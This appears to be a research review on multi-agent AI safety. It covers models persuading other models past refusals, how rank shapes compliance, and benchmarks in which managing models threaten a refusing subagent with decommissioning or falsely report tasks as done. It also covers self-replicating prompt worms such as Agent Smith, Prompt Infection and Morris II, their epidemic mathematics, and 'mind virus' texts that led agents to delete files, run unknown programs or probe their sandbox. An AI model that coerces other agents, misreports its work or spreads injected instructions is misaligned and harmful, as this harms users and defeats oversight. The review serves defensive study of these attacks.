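Nogueira and colleagues also tried an older and smaller target, Qwen2.5-7B, which gave in 78% to 95% of the time depending on the persuader. Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer and even smaller, gave in to the same persuaders 13% to 48% of the time. Newer training therefore seems to have made a much bigger difference than size to how well the target resisted another model. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it is some of the better evidence that safety training carries over to conversations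 between models.

### Does it matter that the persuader is a model?

The essay experiment can't answer this, because the targets had no sign that they were talking to a model and no person tried the same task. It also had no persuader that simply repeated the request, though the timing of the successes helps a little with that gap. Targets had written the essay in 6% of conversations after one message, 22% after two and 26% after three. If the second message had only the same chance of success as the first, the rate after two would have been at most 1 − 0.94², or about 12%. So the second message added something, either a new argument or a switch to fiction. When Opus was the target, it needed no further persuasion in 17% of conversations, writing the essay in its first reply.

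In a much larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues scripted every message themselves instead of using a model as the persuader. They used seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the study's co-authors, had described in people. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make one of six regulated substances. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that left out the principle. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

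Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The researchers had picked substances that the models helped with only sometimes, so the starting rate is a poor guide to how models handle drug requests in general. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from commitment, where the model first answers an easier request of the same kind. Praise and favours added only about seven percentage points each. In an earlier study with the older GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, though some of the requests were much milder, asking the model to insult the researchers.

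The tests of two of the seven principles, authority and unity, come close to changing only the speaker, who exists only as a character in the prompt. In the example prompts for authority, the same question comes from either a stranger or a famous scientist, and compliance rose from 25% to 35%. For unity, the question comes from either a stranger or the listener's sister, and compliance rose from 23% to 45%. Meincke and colleagues did not include a version in which another AI agent asks, which would have been easy to add and close to the missing direct test.

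Compliance with the control prompts, which used no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57% depending on how the researchers set up the question. That spread is much wider than the average effect of persuasion. Compliance was 54% for the controls for one principle, where the example is formatted as a call to a piece of software, and 47% for the commitment principle's controls, where the example is just the bare question. The study was not designed to compare principles, so the seven-point gap is only a hint that models might be less careful with requests that look as if a machine sent them.

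Scripted pressure can therefore wear down a refusal without a second model. A model persuader may mainly add cheap labour. Nogueira and colleagues spent about $105 on 682 conversations, including the judge, or roughly 15 cents per attempt.

Models may also get better at noticing whether a person or a model is writing to them. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the report on behaviour and safety released with the model, Anthropic gave Claude models pairs of programming conversations, one with a person's real messages and one with a model's imitations. More capable models were better at picking out the real person, and this ability is improving faster than the ability to write a convincing imitation. However, spotting the fake in a pair is easier than becoming suspicious unprompted, and nobody knows whether a target that did notice would become more or less careful.

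### What rank does

In the pipeline experiments, the planner held a higher position and also claimed that somebody had approved the task. Two studies come closer to testing rank by itself.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave pairs of agents roles such as school principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. One agent made requests that models should refuse, both from the higher role and from the lower one. All six models complied more often when the requester was a superior. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from superiors and 5.2% of requests from subordinates, and the gaps for the six models ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

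Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported on the study that AI agents "seem to obey authority". They did so only to a limited extent. For most of the models, more than nine in ten requests from a superior failed, and some of the requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Swapping the ranks also changed the character that the responding model was playing, and a model may be more guarded as a principal than as a teacher, whoever is asking. Without a condition in which both agents have the same rank, the study can't separate the effect of the asker's authority from the effect of the responder's character.

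Vijjini and colleagues also report that the gap shrinks in larger models, but they give two different figures for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap is 2.1 points in their main results, about the same as for the 8B version, and 1.1 in a separate comparison of model sizes. The evidence for Mistral is clearer, with a gap of 3.3 points in the 7B model and none in the 24B one.

An instruction can make much more difference than rank. When the researchers defined harmful compliance in the prompt and asked the agents to avoid it, GPT-5's compliance rate fell to 0.3% for superiors and 0.2% for subordinates. Small open models changed much less, and Qwen 2.5 7B still complied with 8.2% of requests from superiors. Compliance did not rise in longer conversations. GPT-5's compliance with superiors was 7.6% by the fifth turn and 7.1% by the fifteenth.

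Vijjini told Science News that the gap arises because models are "simply copying what's happening" in human conversations. Consistent with this, the gap in two model families did not differ significantly before and after training on people's preferences, which suggests that the models had picked it up earlier.

The other study found a far larger effect of rank, on a harmless task. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each copy then saw the other's rating and could change its own. Barkett counted any move towards the other's rating as deference. When the prompts made one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%, a difference of 35 points. When both had equal status, the rates were 44% and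 43%, so rank both raised the junior's rate and lowered the senior's.

The prompts also stated whose judgement should count for more. In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, the difference was 6 points and not statistically significant. Barkett concludes that the models were following instructions about whom to listen to, rather than responding to prestige as people do. If so, the 35 points partly reflect obedience to the person who wrote the prompt, and a developer who doesn't want the deference can leave that instruction out.

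When Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, both deferred about 75% of the time, except that the stronger model's rate fell to 37% when it was also the senior one. He reads this as capability overriding status, but the stronger model deferred to the weaker one as often as the reverse. A simpler explanation may be that two copies of one model often start with the same rating. A copy can't move towards a partner that already agrees with it, so identical pairs have fewer chances to defer.

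The two studies leave much uncertainty about how strongly rank affects safety. A junior agent may readily change a film rating because little depends on it, yet still refuse nearly all of its superior's harmful requests.

### When a subordinate says no

Rank also affects what happens after a refusal, because the agent in charge can keep pushing or falsely report that the work is done. Compassion in Machine Learning, a research organisation, built Manager Coercion Bench (2026) to test how models in charge respond to a refusal when nobody has told them to apply pressure.

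The test is set in an office, where the model needs a small piece of work, such as a tidied data file, from another agent named Atlas. Atlas always politely declines. The model can then write to Atlas again, report the task as finished, or report that it failed. Each message is rated on a nine-step scale of pressure, from rewording the task to threatening Atlas's existence. Six models attempted each of ten office tasks three times in each version of the test.

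In the default version, the model was a peer of Atlas with no stated authority. The four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60, and otherwise went no further than rewording the task. GPT-5.2 began making threats within about four turns, while DeepSeek V4 Pro often went back to polite requests after making one.

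Models applied more pressure when they were made managers. In the versions that hid the scale from the models, the same four made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations (45%) as peers and 166 of 240 (69%) as managers. The peer rate was noticeably lower than the 89 of 120 (74%) in the default version, where models had to label their own messages with a level of pressure. Seeing the whole scale may have suggested such threats to them.

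The scenario also supplied the threat that Atlas would be decommissioned if the work didn't get done, so a model that mentioned this was partly passing on a fact. Atlas was nearly always Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two Claude models were managing another Claude model, whose style they might have recognised. The experiment tested two models from one developer and one from each of four others, so a split between companies is a reasonable description of the results but not yet a firm finding about how the companies train their models.

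Lying followed a different pattern. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek threatened Atlas but did not pretend that it had done the work. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falsely claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no way to report failure. When they could report failure, Grok never lied and Gemini lied once. Adding that option is a simple fix for the lying, but it did not reduce the threats.

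Some models knew or suspected that they were in a test. Only DeepSeek's reasoning was fully visible. It mentioned the possibility in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a peer, while its threats stayed near the maximum in both roles. DeepSeek tended to make threats even in the conversations where it recognised the test, and it may have treated Atlas's fate as less serious because it took the office to be fake. The Claude models, by contrast, may have shown restraint partly because they suspected a test but never wrote that down.

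Reports from ordinary work suggest that politeness in a test doesn't guarantee politeness elsewhere. Staff at Anthropic sometimes found Claude Mythos Preview "disrespectful" towards its subagents. It gave curt orders, explained trivial things at length and left out context the subagent needed. In one case it told a subagent that speed mattered because it might die, and later remarked that the emotional tone was off. Anthropic suggests that short commands may simply be efficient. The missing context seems a greater safety concern than the tone, because it makes a harmful task harder to spot.

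### Where conversations go without a person

In the experiments described so far, at least one of the models had a goal. The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes conversations in which Anthropic connected two copies of the model and told them, in various phrasings, that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were exchanging spiritual phrases, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation.

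Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor because conversations kept ending up there, although nobody had trained the model to do it. Jake Eaton, interviewing Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the pattern as "some sort of feedback loop". Each copy reads a warm and slightly mystical message and replies with one that is a little more so. A person would probably have changed the subject or left. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part began.

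Opus 4 also drifted in this way when it had a task to do. In automated alignment tests, some of which gave it harmful roles, it reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one conversation, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. Opus 4 began by laying out a criminal network with hidden websites and laundered money, and ended by writing single Chinese characters and Buddhist phrases. The drift ended the harmful work only after the model had gone along with it, so it was not a refusal.

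Later Claude models still drift, but no longer towards the blissful ending. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended up sending each other single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but in 55% of its conversations the copies kept discussing their failure to stop talking. Some pairs invented a small task at the start and dropped it within a few turns.

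These conversations can't show whether safety behaviour fades in the same way. Anthropic recorded their topics and endings, but did not insert a harmful request at, say, the thirtieth turn to see whether the model would still refuse it. Such a test would be easy to run and would provide much more evidence about safety than counting emoji.

### Agents that switch sides

Drift matters more in practice when an agent represents somebody. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private goals. Sometimes one agent began to speak as if it were the other. In one conversation, the customer agent started offering a room package, as a hotel employee would, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

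Over more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of this role loss ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the product. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost its role in 64% to 73% of conversations, whatever it was buying. GPT-4o did so in 58% of car sales but 17% of supply deals, and GPT-5 in only 2% to 10% of conversations. The older Llama 3.1 models had rates of around 10%, so newer models were not always better. Letting models reason before they answered lowered the average rate only from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning gave no further improvement.

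Customer agents lost their role more often than seller agents. On average, the loss came between the seventh and eighth turn. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it mostly has models act as a business serving a customer. An agent told to act as the customer has to work against that habit, and when the other party is also an agent, nobody reminds it of its role. They call the failure specific to conversations between agents, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with a human seller.

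In a medical consultation between a doctor agent and a patient agent, most models never lost their role. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a clear difference in authority may keep the agents' roles distinct. If so, rank could have opposite effects on safety, making a junior agent slightly more obedient while helping it stay in its role. But the medical case also lacked competing interests, which could explain the result equally well.

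A customer agent that loses its role and takes the hotel's side is working for the wrong party, much as it would after a successful prompt injection, but without any attacker. The usual measure of success, whether a deal was completed, won't reveal this. The researchers looked for role loss only among the roughly 93% of negotiations that ended in a completed deal, so every case they found would have counted as a success.

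Telling the customer agent in its instructions that it was not responsible for the seller's revenue did little to help the models most prone to the problem. Requiring every message to begin with a short statement of the agent's role worked better, lowering the rate to about 9%. That test covered only GPT and Claude models. It left out Gemini 2.5, the model most prone to the problem, because Gemini could not combine the required format with its tools.

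## Self-replicating prompts: the epidemic model and the first demonstrations

When something went wrong in a two-model conversation, it affected only those two models. A self-replicating prompt makes a model repeat it to other models, which repeat it in turn, so one bad exchange can lead to thousands more. Researchers built the best-known early examples in 2024, using models that newer ones have long since replaced. The theory behind these examples remains more relevant because it separates how much of the spread depends on a model's caution from how much depends on the software around it.

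### What a prompt needs in order to spread

An ordinary jailbreak affects only the model that receives it, so an attacker who wants to jailbreak a thousand agents has to reach each of them. With a self-replicating prompt, the attacker has to reach only one agent, and the agents then spread the prompt to each other. For the prompt to keep spreading, each agent that receives it must follow it, store it until its next contact with another agent, and pass it on in a form that the next agent will also follow.

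Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, defined such prompts formally. If G is a model, a prompt x replicates itself when

G(w + x + y) → payload + x

Here w and y are the harmless text surrounding the prompt, and the payload is the harmful output the attacker wants, such as a list of private phone numbers. Since the output also contains x, the next model to read it receives the same prompt as the first. Cohen and colleagues compare this to older attacks that trick a computer into running data as if it were a program.

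Safety training mostly affects whether the model obeys. Whoever designs the software decides what an agent remembers and whom it can write to.

### Agent Smith

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a crowd of agents that chatted in pairs about pictures. Most agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads both images and text. Each agent had a made-up personality, an album of ten images and a memory of its last three exchanges.

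In every round, the program randomly paired each questioner with an answerer, after assigning those roles at random. The questioner wrote a short plan for the chat, and a separate retrieval program picked the image in the questioner's album that best matched the plan. The questioner then asked about the image and the answerer replied. Both kept the text of the exchange, but only the answerer added the image to its album, removing its oldest image if the album was full.

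The attack was one doctored image placed in one album. Gu and colleagues altered the image's pixels, or only a thin border, until it worked across 512 recorded chats. For the attack to work, the retrieval program had to pick the image whatever the plan said, and both the questioner and the answerer had to respond to it with a particular harmful sentence. Making the image required access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

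When Gu and colleagues gave LLaVA 574 harmful strings directly, it complied with only 28, and they built their attacks from strings it had resisted. With the doctored image, 81% to 91% of the agents in groups of 256 were producing the harmful sentence in the sixteenth round, and 98% or more were doing so by the twenty-fourth. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would have reached at most an eighth of the group in 32 rounds. Two simpler attacks, which put the instructions in plain words on an image or in a chat record, infected no agents.

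The retrieval program selected the image and the software filed it in the next album, so passing it on required no decision from the language model. In three failed attacks with smaller alterations, the image still spread quickly, but few of the agents carrying it produced the exact sentence. Some produced a close variant, which the strict scoring missed. An agent that refused every harmful request could therefore still have infected others.

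### The infection equation

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation from the study of epidemics. In it, p is the share of agents that carry the image, b is the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean answerer, and g is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round.

In a randomly chosen chat, the chance that the questioner carries the image and the answerer doesn't is p(1 − p). The image then passes across with probability b. There is one chat for every two agents, so each round adds bp(1 − p)/2 to the share of carriers, while recovery removes gp. Treating time as continuous gives

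dp/dt = bp(1 − p)/2 − gp

The share of agents that produce harmful output is ap, where a is the chance that a carrier shows symptoms. A model's refusals lower a, but in this simulation they do not change b.

When carriers are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (b/2 − g)p. The image therefore spreads if b > 2g and dies out otherwise. The factor of two arises because a carrier is a questioner only half the time. On average, a carrier infects b/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/g rounds, so early in an outbreak it infects R = b/(2g) others in total. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number, and b > 2g is equivalent to R > 1.

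Growth stops when new infections balance recoveries. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the final share:

p* = 1 − 2g/b

The equation can also be solved exactly. Starting from one carrier among N agents, the number of rounds needed to reach half the final share is very nearly

T = 2/(b − 2g) × ln(N p*)

With b = 1 and g = 0.1, the final share is 80% and R is 5. In a population of a million, T is 2.5 × ln(800,000), or about 34 rounds. Because T grows with the logarithm of N, infecting a population a thousand times larger takes only about 17 more rounds. The table shows how the outcome changes with the two rates, starting from one agent in a million.

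| b | g | R | Final share | Rounds to half the final share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 100% | 28 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 80% | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 60% | 89 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 40% | 64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | dies out |

These times are slightly too short because the agents chat in separate rounds, which makes growth compound more slowly. For b = 1 and g = 0.1, calculating round by round gives about 40 rounds instead of 34.

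The equation also ignores chance, which matters a great deal when there is only one carrier, because that carrier might lose the image before passing it on. If transmission and recovery are independent, such a loss would end about one outbreak in nine at the same two rates.

The simulation with a million agents avoided the problem by starting with 1,024 carriers, though the paper's summary gives the impression that there was only one. By round 22, 96% of the agents were infected. The equation's round-by-round form, with the same starting share, b = 1 and g = 0, also gives 96% at round 22. The simulation, which took eight graphics processors nearly a month, therefore added little evidence beyond showing that b was close to 1 for this model and this retrieval program.

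Gu and colleagues point out that any defence that keeps b at or below 2g must eventually stop the spread, but they leave open how to build one. Later defences, including *Cowpox* (2025) and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), start from the same threshold.

### Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, achieved something similar with text alone, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In their experiments the language model itself copies the prompt, so an agent that refuses breaks the chain of transmission.

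They first attacked pipelines in which only the first agent reads outside material, such as an email or a web page. A prompt hidden in that material told each agent to drop its task, do a different one suited to its role, and repeat the prompt to the next agent. The prompt also carried a shared note that agents could add data to. To steal data, for example, the attack had to hijack an agent that read documents, another that could open a customer file, and a third that could write code to send the file's contents out.

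Lee and Tiwari compared the self-replicating prompt with one that made the first agent give the second a malicious order but had no way to spread the order further. When every agent could read the full message history, the replicating prompt's success rate in scams, malware and manipulated content was 14% higher with GPT-4o and roughly three times as high with GPT-3.5. In data theft with more than three agents, however, the non-replicating prompt did about 8% better. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the prompt made an already complicated task harder. A shared history also makes copying less necessary, since later agents can read the original order.

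Replication mattered most when agents saw only part of the history. The simpler prompt then struggled to get past two agents, while the replicating prompt's success rate fell by about a fifth. A single agent that fails to copy the prompt there protects every later agent. If each handover succeeds 90% of the time, a prompt gets through all four handovers in a five-agent pipeline 66% of the time (0.9^4).

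The attacks failed more often against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, but usually because GPT-3.5 garbled the prompt, made errors or did nothing. It ignored the malicious prompt in only 9% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 66%. Lee and Tiwari describe these as percentages of all attacks, but they are more likely percentages of the failed ones, since nearly every attack got past several of the defences they tested. GPT-3.5's lack of skill protected it by accident, and a more capable model may lose that protection without becoming any more cautious.

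Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, beginning with one infected resident. The prompt reached everyone in 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50. A town five times as large therefore took 2.3 times as long to infect, more than the 1.7 times that purely logarithmic growth would give.

Whether the prompt spread depended on memory. The agents recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, with importance rated by a model from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the infectious prompt an average rating of 1.9, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a line that manipulated the rating, it rose to 10 and the infection took over the town. The agents were equally willing to obey in both cases, so the difference came entirely from whether they kept the prompt.

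### Telling agents who is speaking

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM tagging, in which the software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. If models obeyed the prompt only because they mistook it for a user's request, the label should have stopped most attacks.

Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. This fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the speaker more by a message's style than by its official marker. A model may also correctly identify text as coming from another agent and still follow it.

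Tagging worked much better in combination with other defences. When paired with tagging, an instruction never to modify the user's instructions cut the success rate to 3%, and repeating the user's request around the other agents' messages cut it to 16%. Tagging and marking, which inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's, together stopped every attack. None of these other defences worked well alone. Marking alone blocked every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once Lee and Tiwari adapted their prompt to it.

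Identifying a message's sender may help a model only when it also has some indication of how to treat that sender. Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand, so the results for the combinations are less certain than they look. They acknowledge that prompts found by automated search might get through.

### Morris II, the email worm

Cohen and colleagues aimed their attack at email assistants. They named it Morris II after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988, because students at Cornell had developed both.

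The email assistant in the demonstration saves incoming mail in a searchable database. When its user writes or answers an email, it finds the most relevant old messages and gives them to the model as background. The attacker sends one email containing the prompt, which the assistant saves. Later the user replies to somebody else, and the search retrieves the attacker's email. The model follows the prompt, copying it into the reply along with private details from other messages. The reply is then saved in the recipient's database, where a later search can retrieve it.

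Cohen and colleagues call this a "zero-click" attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the term means only that nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. The application still has to store the email, retrieve it and use it automatically. The leaked details also went to the user's correspondents, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues ran the worm only in the laboratory, on an assistant they had built. They acknowledge that the copied material is visible in the draft, so a user who reads emails before sending them would probably notice it.

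The chance of infecting a new mailbox depends on how often the assistant retrieves the malicious email and how often the model copies it out correctly. Retrieving more old emails raises the first rate but lowers the second. The first version of the study tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 of one researcher's own emails. The table gives the results for Gemini Pro.

| Emails retrieved | Chance of retrieving the worm | Chance of copying it and leaking data | Emails per new infection |
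| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |

For a later version, Cohen and colleagues used 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and mainly tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 20 emails retrieved, the worm infected a new mailbox about once in every five emails. When the assistant retrieved 70% of a mailbox, it picked up the worm 77% of the time if the malicious email opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, but less than 20% of the time if it opened with a general greeting.

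The later version also followed the worm through 20 mailboxes in a row, ensuring each time that the assistant retrieved it. The success rate stayed above 90% until the eleventh mailbox, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the assistant retrieved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying the worm almost perfectly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. As with GPT-4o, skill at following instructions made a model better at spreading the worm.

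It is less clear that safety training failed here. Like many prompt injections, the worm consisted mostly of instructions to do ordinary work, in this case copying text and listing contact details. The study had no condition in which the user openly made the same request, so it can't show whether a model is less careful with instructions that arrive in an email from someone else.

A worm is also easier to catch because it has to copy itself. Cohen and colleagues built a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that checks for unusually close overlap between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary emails. It was less accurate on a different collection of emails, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about it.

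A version of the attack still worked on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, according to *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025).

### Where the equation's assumptions fail

The infection equation assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Agent Smith and the simulated towns were built that way, but email users mostly write to the same few people, and subagents may talk only to the agent that started them. An outbreak can die out within a group that has few links to the rest.

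Uneven connections can also make an outbreak harder to stop. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how things spread through networks, explains that the threshold depends on the network's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue rises with the number of connections, especially when some members, called hubs, have very many. In certain large networks dominated by hubs, the threshold falls to zero, so even a barely contagious prompt could persist. An orchestrator that exchanges messages with hundreds of subagents is a hub. A developer who found b slightly below 2g could therefore wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

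The equation also treats all agents as identical. Gu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by running half the agents on LLaVA and half on another open model, InstructBLIP, and nearly all still became infected. But they had designed the image to work on both models, and every agent used the same retrieval program, so the test doesn't show that the image would work on a model the attacker had never seen.

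If a share s of the agents is immune, the threshold becomes b(1 − s) > 2g. With b = 1 and g = 0.1, the prompt dies out once 80% of the agents resist it. If R is only 2, 50% is enough. Safety training that holds in most agents can therefore protect the rest, provided the resistant agents neither keep the prompt nor pass it on. This estimate also assumes that all agents spread the prompt equally. In tests on newer models, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a few agents did most of the spreading, so it may matter a lot which agents resist.

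Fixed rates are the least realistic assumption. In Agent Smith, an agent recovers when newer images push the doctored one out of its album. An agent receives a new image in half of the rounds, so recovery should take about four rounds when the album holds only two images. That makes g about 0.25, so the equation predicts a final infected share of at most 50%. In the simulation, the share passed 90% by about round 24, probably because once most agents are infected, most of the new images they receive are copies of the doctored one, so they stop recovering. The equation therefore underestimates infection in the late stages of this kind of outbreak.

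For text, the error may run the other way. An image file stays the same however often software copies it, but a model that rewrites a prompt can introduce mistakes. In the example with b = 1 and g = 0.1, when the worm had reached half its final share, a typical carrier would hold a copy roughly fifteen steps removed from the original. In the Morris II tests, copying had begun to fail within that many steps. A text worm could therefore slow down well before it reached the predicted share, unless the models copied as faithfully as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

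The equation also assumes that one contact is enough to infect an agent, however many others the agent has met. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) contrasts this with complex contagion, in which a member changes only after a large enough fraction of its neighbours has changed. A single carrier then usually infects no one, while a small cluster can convert the agents around it, and no single reproduction number determines the outcome. The assumption holds for a doctored image, which needs only one contact. But if agents pick up bad habits only after seeing several peers get away with them, the equation would be wrong for predicting how those habits spread.

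## Self-replicating prompts: tests on newer models and what limits the spread

In several of the 2024 demonstrations, software did most of the copying, so a cautious model had little chance to stop an outbreak. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested newer models in settings where a text spreads only if agents choose to pass it on, which gives safety training a chance to stop it at each agent. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an agent behave in ways that spread it to other agents.

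### Breeding the texts

It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers used a simple form of artificial selection. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variations on a pool of candidate texts. The researchers tried each candidate on a group of agents, scored how well it spread, and gave the best ones back to Kimi for another round. A typical search ran for 9 to 14 rounds. Because a mediocre text can do well once by luck, they retested the winners from one of the two settings on longer chains of agents.

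They chose Kimi partly because Claude models refused to write mind viruses. Claude Opus 4.6 did help with one text after some coaxing, but they found Opus 4.7 much more cautious.

The winning texts were full of consciousness, persistence, resonance and science-fiction jargon, much like the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. This style came mostly from Kimi, the model that wrote the texts, and not from selection. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of texts before selection and 99% after, and resonance in 29% before and 22% after. The style may still help a little, since removing it tended to weaken the harmful texts more than the harmless ones.

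### A coding team of six

In the first setting, six agents worked through a shared list of programming tasks. One had the mind virus in its system message and could only send messages to the others. After 30 turns, the program warned the other agents that they were about to lose their context and let them write a last note in their memory files. A judge model then read each file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

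Papadopoulos and colleagues tested texts on two mostly harmless ideas, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of one country over the world and of AI over people. The text on AI supremacy infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The text on AI welfare infected agents on all of these models except DeepSeek, whose agents never wrote it into their memory files, apparently because they lacked the skill.

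Infected teams abandoned their work. A group of Haiku agents started writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. Gemini agents infected with the AI supremacy text wrote scripts to keep the text in place and often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined. In one of 20 trials, they also probed the network around their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in.

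The evidence that the stronger models are immune is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers bred the harmful texts on Gemini 3 Flash, so they tested Sonnet and GPT-5.4 with texts tuned to a different model. The evidence for Haiku's immunity is better, because the researchers first tried to breed harmful texts on Haiku itself and failed every time.

The spread also depended on which agents could write to each other. In one version, the first agent could write to only one teammate, who could write to everyone else. Far fewer agents picked up the idea, because it usually failed to get past that teammate. But the texts had evolved in a team where the first agent could write to everyone directly, so they had not been selected for whether a second agent would pass them on.

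### A chain of agents that forget

The second setting directly tested how prompts pass from one agent to another. Two agents met, had ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. One of these files held the agent's standing instructions, which the agent could rewrite. The program inserted them into the agent's system message whenever it started up, a design that imitates OpenClaw. Newly infected agents then met a new batch of agents, and the process repeated.

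Some of the ideological texts were still being passed on after ten handovers, but often without their original content. Each agent restated the idea in its own words, usually in a milder form, and mixed it with its existing instructions. One text about American dominance lost its politics and became a reminder that agents depend on a certain type of processor and on the Linux operating system, yet it kept spreading. Texts with instructions to copy them word for word kept their content best.

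The researchers also bred four texts that each made agents perform a specific action. One made the agent write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, and another made it secretly add a label to files that programmers saved. The third made it delete files from a user's home folder, and the fourth made it download and run a program from an unknown source. All four spread among both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash agents, and the infection rate stayed roughly level from one handover to the next.

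How well an agent spread a text depended heavily on where it had saved it. The table follows infected agents into their next meeting.

| Where the agent saved the text | Share of infected agents | Passed it on | Never raised it | Target did not take it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Together these figures give an infection rate of about 50% per meeting, so by the threshold in the infection equation, a text would keep spreading if each carrier met more than two fresh agents. Most of the difference between the rows came from how often carriers raised the text with the target. When agents that had used another file raised it, it spread in about 55% of cases, compared with 71% for the rest. Preventing agents from rewriting their own standing instructions would therefore remove the main route of spread,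 even if no model became more cautious.

A longer experiment suggests that texts can also get better at spreading without a researcher breeding them. After 20 handovers, some altered versions of two of the four texts infected more agents than the originals. The researchers had deleted all other files between meetings to make the changes easier to follow, so this may happen less readily in ordinary use.

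### Which agents resisted

Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain. Even when the researchers put a text into its standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Attempts to breed texts that would infect Sonnet failed, even when the content was harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, but its resistance weakened somewhat when its standing instructions were blank. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku, a smaller model, even though it had resisted the AI supremacy text in the coding team. Neither a model's general ability nor its resistance to one kind of text reliably predicted whether it would resist others.

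An agent's existing instructions also affected the spread. Agents with blank instructions were the easiest to infect. A detailed personality did not protect an agent, and one playing a pirate installed the unknown program and promised to pass the text on. Agents with programming tasks spread the texts less, mainly because carriers kept to their tasks and didn't mention the texts, rather than out of caution. Telling agents that they had joined a network of unfamiliar agents also lowered infection, in this case by making them more suspicious of what they read.

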